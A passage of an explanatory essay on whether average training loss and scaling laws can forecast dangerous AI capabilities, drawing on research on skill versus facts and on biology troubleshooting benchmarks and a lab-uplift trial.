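# Do dangerous AI skills depend on general reasoning that average training loss measures?

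## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do software agents that write code or operate a computer with little supervision. Some of what the models can do is dangerous if misused. Governments and AI companies worry especially about help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, and they want to know how much a new model will help with these before anyone builds it.

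Forecasters can predict a model's average loss, which is its mean error in predicting text, fairly well in advance. One argument is that average loss may be a decent guide to danger, even though very little of the world's text concerns weapons or hacking, because dangerous tasks are hard mostly for the same reasons that other tasks are.

### Tokens, loss and compute

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. The collection of web pages prepared for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

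Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The developer runs text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

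A model's loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.01 nats at a probability of 0.99, 0.69 nats at 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01. Average loss is the mean of these losses over a broad sample of text, and lower is better. Domain loss is the mean over text about one subject.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which Kaplan and colleagues approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations. As compute grows, average loss falls along a smooth curve:

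L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is compute, and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to their data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each tenfold increase buys a reduction of about 11%. Doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data, cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss that way would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. Progress on this measure is slow but very regular: the relation with compute held over eight orders of magnitude. (Later versions add a floor, because some text is unpredictable however good the model.)

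Scaling laws have limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that the laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, but that researchers must be careful when extrapolating from them. It also cites earlier work that found published estimates hard to reproduce. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge (2026) writes that clear laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of text, though people routinely use the word "scaling" much more broadly.

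Few people care about loss for its own sake. They care about what a model can do, which is usually measured with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmark scores also depend on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for outputs that pass some check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This makes it harder to forecast what a model can do from average loss, which describes the model before post-training and which post-training does not aim to lower.

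### Why a narrow subject barely moves the average

Suppose that a subject fills a share w of the tokens in the sample. Then

average loss = w × (loss on the subject) + (1 − w) × (loss on everything else)

If the loss on the subject falls by d and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by w × d, where w is the subject's share of the tokens. As an illustration, if w is 0.00001 (one token in 100,000) and d is 1 nat, the average falls by 0.00001 nats.

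A fall of 1 nat is a large improvement, since the model now gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability it gave before. But if that fall occurs on only one token in 100,000, an average loss of 2 nats drops by just 0.0005%. On the curve above, a developer would get the same drop from 0.01% more compute, and nobody would spot it on a training chart. A subject with this share of the training data need not be obscure. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would account for 100 million tokens, or roughly 70 million words, enough to fill several hundred long books.

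Arithmetic alone also doesn't let us infer the change in loss on a narrow subject from the change in average loss. If the average falls by 0.1 nats, loss on the subject could fall by 1 nat, stay the same, or rise.

Average loss and loss on a rare subject could still improve together in practice. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books, Wikipedia and other collections. Loss on those collections improved along with loss on web pages, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging, but the collections were broad, so the result is weak evidence about a subject that makes up one token in 100,000.

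Skills are diluted in the average in the same way, which people tend to overlook. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always picks correctly. In a sentence about a woman eating ice cream, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Any reader would notice the mistake, but it barely changes the average loss. Subtler failures, such as a story that describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. An important ability can therefore have almost no effect on average loss, so forecasting a skill from that loss requires some reason to expect the skill to appear as the loss falls.

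### The counterargument

Gwern argues that a model first improves by learning crude regularities like letter frequencies, spelling and stock phrases. After that, the remaining errors are in places where good prediction takes some grasp of causes, of what people in a story want, or of where an argument is heading. Gwern summarizes this as "The last bits are deepest". On this view, the late improvements are tiny because the skills behind them are seldom needed to predict the next token, but a model can make them only by learning those skills.

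Applied to dangerous capability, the argument runs:

1. General skill, rather than knowledge of rare facts, is the limiting ingredient of dangerous tasks.
2. Average loss tracks general skill.
3. So average loss is informative about dangerous capability.

General skill here means reasoning, planning and error correction that carry over from one subject to another. Rare facts are specific statements that appear in few documents and are hard to infer from common knowledge. The limiting ingredient is the one that would raise the chance of success most if it improved.

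The argument also assumes, though its three lines don't state it, that the needed facts are available whenever the skill is. Either the model memorised them in pretraining, or it can look them up with a search tool or in documents that the user supplies. If a task needs both the facts and the skill, the chance of success is roughly the chance of having the facts multiplied by the chance of using them well, so the model fails if either chance is zero. The assumption seems fairly safe for anything in a textbook. It is much less safe for facts that are secret, that developers have removed from the training text, or that experts know from practice and have never written down.

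Each part of the argument could turn out false, and it helps to know what that would look like.

The premise that general skill is the limiting factor is testable in principle, because an experimenter can vary a model's skill and its access to facts separately, but few people want to run the full test on a real weapon. The premise would be false if a weak model given the right documents did about as well as a strong one. A large improvement in a strong model's results when it is given those documents would also be evidence against it.

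Average loss would fail to track general skill if two models had the same average loss but very different scores on reasoning tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this for mathematics, where the best score attainable from a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising over time. Lower loss may also come from something other than general skill. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) presented and doubted the argument that falling loss should lead to general intelligence, and suggested in the discussion under the essay that models improve largely by memorising their training text in compressed form. For example, a model might sort a short list of numbers by averaging over many programming tutorials it has stored, without having learned a sorting procedure.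 If memorisation were the main source of progress, loss could keep falling for a long time while reasoning barely improved.

The essay's forecast that the models' abstract reasoning would amount to little now looks wrong. Bengio and colleagues record that by 2025 AI systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. However, those systems had further training in reasoning after pretraining, so their success does not show that falling loss produced the ability.

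The conclusion can fail even if both premises hold as tendencies, because two quantities that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose that lower average loss had a correlation of 0.7 with general skill, and general skill had a correlation of 0.7 with success at dangerous tasks. The correlation between lower average loss and success at dangerous tasks could then be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. If average loss were related to that success only through general skill, the correlation would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and average loss would account for about a quarter of the variation between models. Ranking a set of models by average loss and again by success at dangerous tasks would test the conclusion directly, by showing whether the two orders agree.

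### The case that a smooth average misleads

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They accept that average loss falls predictably and that falling loss goes along with better results across many tasks taken together, but they deny that this lets anyone predict a particular ability. Any one task is a "tiny slice" of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day.

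Their examples come from obsolete models, but the pattern is still instructive. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion.

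Arithmetic is a very general skill rather than a rare fact, yet models learned it late and quickly while average loss fell slowly. The paper is therefore relevant to the link between average loss and skill, even if a lack of general skill turns out to be what holds models back on every dangerous task. Ganguli and colleagues add that a model's users and even its developers may not know of an ability until someone happens to try the right input. A forecaster who watches only average loss cannot learn that such an ability exists.

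Sudden change can come from multiplying the success rates of many steps. In a comment exchange under the 2021 essay, janus considered a task of 100 steps in which any error makes the whole task fail. The middle column below restates the reliability of each step as a loss.

| Chance that one step succeeds | Loss per step (nats) | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00003 |
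| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

A gain of less than 0.1 nats per step turns a task that almost always fails into one that succeeds more than a third of the time. nostalgebraist replied that the effect matters only while reliability is passing through this range. Ordinary writing also takes many steps, but its quality improves gradually because an odd word choice seldom ruins a text. The calculation also leaves out agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. Their chance of success is not the product of their per-step success rates, but forecasters would then have to predict when that skill will arrive too.

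Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found that mean loss followed a power law across model sizes, while the loss on some individual tokens dropped abruptly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, confirmed this pattern in more than 100 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays flat, drops within a short stretch of training, and then levels off. The average is smooth because it combines many such drops at different times. The drops come early for books, papers and general web text, and late for rare tokens, reasoning text and code. This order is a concern because dangerous skills look more like what models learn late.

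Benchmark scoring weakens the connection further. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability assigned to the available answers, the share of such questions dropped to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relation again. This happens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong if one wrong answer gained even more.

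Average loss is still useful to a forecaster, because these problems weaken a forecast of when an ability will appear more than a rough ranking of which models are more capable. Some of the jumps may also be partly a result of how ability was measured. In the addition results, the model that scored 80% was thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, with no results in between to show how steep the climb was. Sudden changes also aren't necessarily random. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a given token tends to drop at nearly the same point when they repeat a training run from a different random start. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Better measurement will not smooth away all of them, because some real tasks have all-or-nothing outcomes, such as a break-in that fails if the last of its hundred steps fails.

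## How to separate facts, domain know-how and general skill

The counterargument divides what a dangerous task requires into rare facts and general skill. This leaves out much of what experts have, which can't be looked up and wouldn't be useful in another job, and some of which is manual skill. It is more accurate to divide expertise into four categories: facts, domain know-how, manual skill and general skill.

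| Ingredient | What it is | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Statements found in few documents and hard to infer | The right document |
| Domain know-how | Practised patterns for solving problems in one field, such as what usually causes a given failure | Many worked cases from that field |
| General skill | Reasoning and planning that work in any subject | A more capable person or model, from any field |
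| Hands-on skill | Physical technique that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly | Practice with the equipment |

The last column gives a rough test. If one page of text would fix the problem, a fact was missing, but if fixing it would take a hundred past cases, know-how was missing.

### Where the boundaries blur

Suppose a car stalls whenever its engine gets hot. The manufacturer may have issued a bulletin with a rare fact, that a sensor in that year's model fails in the heat. A mechanic who has never seen the bulletin uses know-how to check the ignition coil and the fuel pump first, because those were usually to blame in past cases. Changing one part at a time and checking whether the fault has gone is general skill, and it works just as well on a broken spreadsheet. Getting a seized bolt out without snapping it is hands-on skill.

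The mechanic's know-how is hard to tell apart from facts, because someone could write it down as a long list of facts about which faults cause which symptoms, and how often. But the mechanic knows thousands of these facts and weighs them against each other, so a single page from a colleague replaces very little of that know-how.

Domain know-how can also be mistaken for general skill. A chess master who takes up bridge starts more or less as a beginner. Since so little of the master's ability carries over, most of it is know-how, even though working out a line ten moves deep looks like pure reasoning. So a step in a dangerous task may take hard thinking, but that doesn't show that a generally better model will manage it.

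Some know-how is hard to convey in text even though it involves no physical technique. For example, no textbook can fully teach a doctor what a faint shadow on a lung scan looks like. A model would lack this know-how if it learned only from text, but it might acquire it from a million labelled scans. What an AI system can learn therefore depends on how much of their expertise people have recorded and in what form.

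A good programmer learning an unfamiliar language lacks some facts, but they are common ones that can be found in a manual. The skills of tracing a bug and breaking a problem into parts carry over from the old language. They carry over less well to plumbing, so generality is a matter of degree. Programming also counts for far more in average loss than engine diagnosis does. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix in which about 20% of the documents contained code.

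Experiments by Roberts and colleagues also show a measurable difference between facts and skill. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. They tested many such combinations at nine compute budgets, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The best models for answering factual questions were larger, and trained on less text, than the best models for writing code, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning. The difference remained when the two tasks had equal shares of relevant training data. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

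This complicates the use of average loss, because the average mixes facts and skill in proportions that depend on the test text. At the smallest compute budget, changing the test text moved the estimated best model size by more than 30%. The effect shrank as budgets grew but still exceeded 10% at the three largest.

### Whether reasoning is built from learned procedures

General skill might be a very large collection of know-how. A model that has seen enough worked solutions in enough fields would look like a general reasoner while doing something closer to applying know-how from each field. It would then be strong in subjects with many worked examples and weak in subjects with few, so a low average loss would be weaker evidence of skill in a rare subject.

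*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which training documents influence a model's reasoning. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions each. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate from the model's gradients how much a document changed the probability of a given answer, because retraining the model without each document would take far too much computation. They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for every question.

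For factual questions, the models mostly relied on a different set of documents for each question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though the full sample of documents contained answers to many of the intermediate steps. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, for instance with a few lines of code that compute a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

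This is good evidence against the idea that models only look up stored answers. It is weaker evidence for general skill, because influence mostly did not carry over from one kind of mathematics to another. A procedure that works for every slope but doesn't help with arithmetic is closer to domain know-how. Code was influential for all the tasks, which suggests something more widely shared. The study covered only a small sample of the training text, so it would have missed very rare documents that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think such reliance is unlikely because the top documents were so relevant.

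Newer work gives some support to the idea that part of reasoning is not tied to any subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract data from simple algorithms, which contained no facts about the world, and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage made the later training more effective in several of these areas.

Post-training can teach a model procedures that pretraining never showed it. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this on an artificial task, rewriting strings of symbols by fixed rules. They pretrained a small model on single rule applications, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right final symbol. Many of the problems in this second stage were too long to solve one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved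 17.5% of 80 held-out problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step, and they found that the model had learned valid shortcuts that merged several rules into one move. A 4-billion-parameter language model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and used them on a type of problem that its training had never required.

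*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that post-training can only draw out what pretraining put in. Its main evidence is that further training on just 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning to the level of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which suggests that most of the ability was already there. But the symbol experiment is better evidence on whether anything new can appear, because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew exactly what the pretraining text contained. They also found that the new strategies depended on how pretraining had organised the basic steps. The two results are compatible if pretraining teaches the basic steps and reinforcement learning can combine them into new strategies. Average loss on pretraining text would then reflect how well a model has learned the basic steps, but miss much of its ability to combine them.

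### When skill can make up for missing facts

Even after separating the ingredients, a forecaster has to know how they combine. In a compensating model, more skill makes up for missing facts. The mechanic without the bulletin still finds the bad sensor by elimination, only more slowly. In an all-needed model, a gap in any one ingredient causes failure, however good the others are. For example, a traveller who doesn't know the code to a locked door can't work it out by reasoning.

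The all-needed model has a simple form:

P = k × s^n

P is the chance of success, k is the chance that the needed facts are available, s is the reliability of each step, and n is the number of steps. For a task of 20 steps:

| Facts available (k) | Reliability per step (s) | Chance of success (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

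In the top row, full knowledge would double the chance of success, while halving the error rate at each step would triple it, so skill is the main limit there. If the facts are available only 1% of the time, perfect skill cannot raise success above 1%, but supplying the facts would raise it from about 0.1% to 12%.

Perfecting the facts multiplies success by 1/k, and perfecting the skill multiplies it by 1/s^n, so perfecting the facts helps more whenever k is smaller than s^n. With 20 steps at a reliability of 0.9, that threshold is 0.12. With 50 steps it falls to about 0.005, so skill is the limiting factor in long tasks unless the facts are very unlikely to be available. The counterargument is most convincing for these tasks. But at a reliability of 0.99, the threshold for 20 steps rises to 0.82, and facts become the limiting factor unless they are very likely to be available. The counterargument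 could therefore hold for one generation of models but not the next.

The formula also treats the facts a task needs as a single package, which can understate the effect of missing facts. When a task needs several separate facts, gaps compound in the same way as unreliable steps. If it needs ten and each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, k is only 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

A model may have the knowledge and skills a task needs and still fail to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with made-up biographies of thousands of invented people, which no model could have seen before. A model was trained to recall some of the facts from memory and to reason over others given in the prompt. It then answered only 35% of questions that needed both skills correctly, even when the kind of question was familiar. Training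 directly on combined questions raised this to 90%, but the model got only 18% right when a question involved a kind of relationship left out of its practice questions. Reinforcement learning on combined questions worked much better on these new questions, provided that the model had first learned the two skills separately. A forecast that multiplies k by s^n therefore assumes that the model can combine its knowledge and skills, which may take separate training.

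The formula also assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, and that one uncorrected error ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well these assumptions hold when models are given both the facts and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, and had to keep a running total as the words appeared. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, about what a constant reliability of 0.95 per turn would give.

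The models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Larger models did keep going for longer, even though the task didn't require them to remember or plan anything. This directly supports the idea that some gains from scale have nothing to do with facts.

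Results from longer and more realistic tasks are harder to interpret. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant, because the agents still going after many steps are mostly those with easy tasks. Researchers have to run the same task repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart.

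Retries and error correction both raise the chance of success, but neither supplies missing facts. Suppose that an agent with k = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets ten independent attempts at the 20-step task, that failed attempts have no consequences, and that the agent can recognise success. Its chance of success rises from 0.06 to 0.36. More attempts can't raise it above 0.5, because every attempt fails if the facts are missing. If the agent instead catches and repairs half of its errors, s rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and its chance on a single attempt rises from 0.06 to 0.18. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models can correct some of their errors when they work on a long puzzle in short pieces and look a few steps ahead before committing. With either remedy, missing facts account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

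Unless, of course, the agent can find the facts out. If r is the chance that it recovers a missing fact by inference, experiment or search, the formula becomes

P = (k + (1 − k) × r) × s^n

When r is zero, this is the all-needed model. As r approaches 1, it becomes a compensating model, because r depends largely on skill. The two models then differ in the value of r for a particular kind of fact. That value should be high for anything that follows from textbook science, and close to zero for an arbitrary code or a secret measurement.

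### Measuring the split

A two-by-two experiment is the cleanest way to find out which ingredient limits a task. The experimenter gives the task to a weak reasoner and a strong reasoner, testing each once without the needed facts (closed-book) and once with them (open-book). The table shows the formula's predictions for a 20-step task when k is 0.5 without the supplied facts, and s is 0.9 for the weak reasoner and 0.95 for the strong one. The compensating row is based on the further assumption that the strong reasoner recovers 80% of the missing facts and the weak one recovers none.

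| | Weak, facts withheld | Weak, facts supplied | Strong, facts withheld | Strong, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-needed | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Compensating | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The main effect of an ingredient is the average difference it makes across both levels of the other. In the all-needed row, supplying the facts adds 0.12 on average and using the stronger reasoner adds 0.18. The interaction is how much one ingredient changes the benefit of the other. It is positive in the all-needed row because facts add 0.06 for the weak reasoner and 0.18 for the strong one. In the compensating row, facts still add 0.06 for the weak reasoner but only 0.04 for the strong one, so the interaction is negative.

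A strong reasoner that already scores 98% without being given the facts has almost no room to improve when it gets them. Its reasoning then seems to make up for missing facts, even if it already knew them. Stronger models usually do know more facts, so withholding facts may not deprive both models of the same information. Invented facts, like the made-up biographies, solve this problem but are less realistic. If the experimenter supplies a passage that contains the answer, the task tests reading comprehension instead of reasoning.

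Know-how could be a third thing for experiments to supply or withhold. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) broke worked solutions into 32 million short how-to procedures and let models retrieve them while answering hard mathematics, science and coding questions. This raised accuracy by 8.9% over a baseline that used the same computation without the procedures. Retrieving ordinary documents helped reasoning models little and sometimes hurt their performance. On such questions, the models could still gain from know-how, and a lack of facts was apparently not their main limitation.

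Another method is to compare performance on questions that need the same steps but different facts. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) wrote 144 such pairs of science problems, such as a gas-pressure calculation and an acidity calculation, and compared models with and without extended reasoning. If reasoning helped on only one problem of a pair, they attributed the gain to knowledge. By this criterion, 91% of the gains depended on knowledge.

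The idea is clever, but the result is weak. When the researchers switched reasoning on in one model, it got 21 questions right that it had previously missed and missed 20 that it had previously got right, which looks like noise. If 21 gains fell at random among the 288 questions, about 96% of the affected pairs would show a gain on only one side, compared with the 89.5% the paper reports for that model. About 23% of the model calls also returned no valid response. The researchers do call their ratio an upper bound and restrict their conclusion to problems of three to five steps.

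Sorting existing test questions into recall and reasoning takes less work. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used expert labels to train a program that sorts medical questions, and classed only 32.8% of the questions in common benchmarks as mainly reasoning. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) sorts whole exams, counting the first step of the US medical licensing exam as recall and the later steps, which are built around patient cases, as reasoning. These labels describe how a person would answer a question, but a model that has read thousands of similar cases may answer a "reasoning" question from know-how or even from memory.

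### What the WMDP benchmark measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything hazardous, they asked about topics close to the hazardous knowledge, or about its earlier stages and components, and removed sensitive material. The benchmark is also used to test "unlearning" methods, which try to erase such knowledge from a finished model.

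WMDP mainly tests knowledge, although some of its cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret code. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into steps that work. This is the all-needed model in words, and in the formula WMDP gives a rough estimate of k but little information about s. The claim about low scores holds only while the model has to rely on memory, because a search tool or a user's documents can raise k without changing the score.

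The biology part is also easy to guess. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, almost a third of the total. O'Brien and colleagues set these aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust version. One of their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the robust ones.

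A model that knows some biology may spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question, so the robust version probably discards some real knowledge too. But other cues, such as the length of an answer, have nothing to do with biology. A model that gets better at exploiting those cues will score higher on both WMDP and other multiple-choice tests, even if it has learned nothing dangerous.

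## Troubleshooting laboratory work: evidence from biology

WMDP mainly measures knowledge. Someone who wanted to produce a pathogen would also have to get experiments to work, and experiments often fail for reasons that aren't obvious. Cells die overnight, or a step that worked last week yields nothing. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, OpenAI hypothesises that learning wet-lab skills is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, cells and other biological material. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people find hard to put into words.

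If OpenAI is right, laboratory troubleshooting is a good place to test the premise that general skill is what limits performance on dangerous tasks. Working out why an experiment failed looks like general reasoning, since it involves listing possible causes and ruling them out one at a time. But an experienced biologist may do it mostly from know-how, and may need trained eyes and hands to notice the problem at all.

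### What the tests ask

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions on practical work with viruses. It covers methods that someone could misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A test-taker must pick every true statement and no false ones to get credit. A random guess succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten, so guessing helps much less than on WMDP.

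The 36 virologists in SecureBio's sample averaged 22.1%. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the virologists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The scoring rule makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. If every question had six statements and test-takers judged each one independently, a score of 22% would mean judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 56% would mean judging about 91% correctly. The model is still clearly better at judging a single claim about an experiment, but not by the factor of two and a half that the scores suggest.

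ProtocolQA, a test from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses published protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that FutureHouse changed or removed steps, and that test-takers have to work out from a described result which step needs fixing. In the original multiple-choice version, experts with internet access scored about 79%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% in 2024, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

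OpenAI later turned 108 of the questions into short-answer questions. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% on this version. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, two years after an OpenAI model had outscored the experts on multiple choice. For both people and models, recognising the right correction in a list seems to be much easier than thinking of it.

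OpenAI uses two more tests of its own. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about things known only to specialists or to people who have tried a procedure themselves. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 short-answer questions on 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own work, with realistic mistakes added. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results. The bar is the score that OpenAI uses as a warning level: the 80th percentile of experts on three of the tests, and the most common expert answer to each question on the tacit-knowledge test. (The 2025 model card describes the same 54% on ProtocolQA as an expert consensus.)

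| Test | Expert bar | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, so the last column counts every refusal as a correct answer. This gives an upper limit on how well the model could score if it didn't refuse. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two columns are so far apart that we can infer little about the model's ability from the result.

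TroubleshootingBench is the most informative of the four about the premise. Its protocols are not available online, so the model can't have memorised them, and each question describes the procedure and the failure, which makes it close to an open-book test. The model beat the expert bar on this test but fell short on ProtocolQA, whose protocols are published and whose errors are glaring. Different experts sat the two tests, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if performance depended mainly on recalling particular protocols, one would expect the opposite result.

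Related tests have produced similar results. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test applies the VCT format to the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), every model tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' reference score. The experts answered only questions in their own specialities, which should have favoured them.

However, test questions leave out some of what makes troubleshooting hard. For the newer version of ProtocolQA, described in *LABBench2* (2026), expert question writers must add an error that would cause an unambiguous negative result. In a real laboratory, the result may be ambiguous, several things may be wrong at once, and the cause may not appear in the written protocol.

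*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) came closer to real conditions. The benchmark, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the source of ProtocolQA, used 20 decisions from the records of working laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an AI agent saw everything that existed when the decision was due and had to commit to a next step. The agent was then graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

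The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they already had the relevant knowledge, so better judgement about what mattered would have helped them more than additional facts. This is good evidence for part of the premise, although the benchmark is small and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one. It does not show whether that judgement is a general skill or something people learn by running many experiments of the same type.

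### The Active Site trial

Tests of models alone can't measure whether a person with a model gets further in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on that question, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two good benchmarks, VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). However, the trial took a team of four more than a year.

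The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The participants then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

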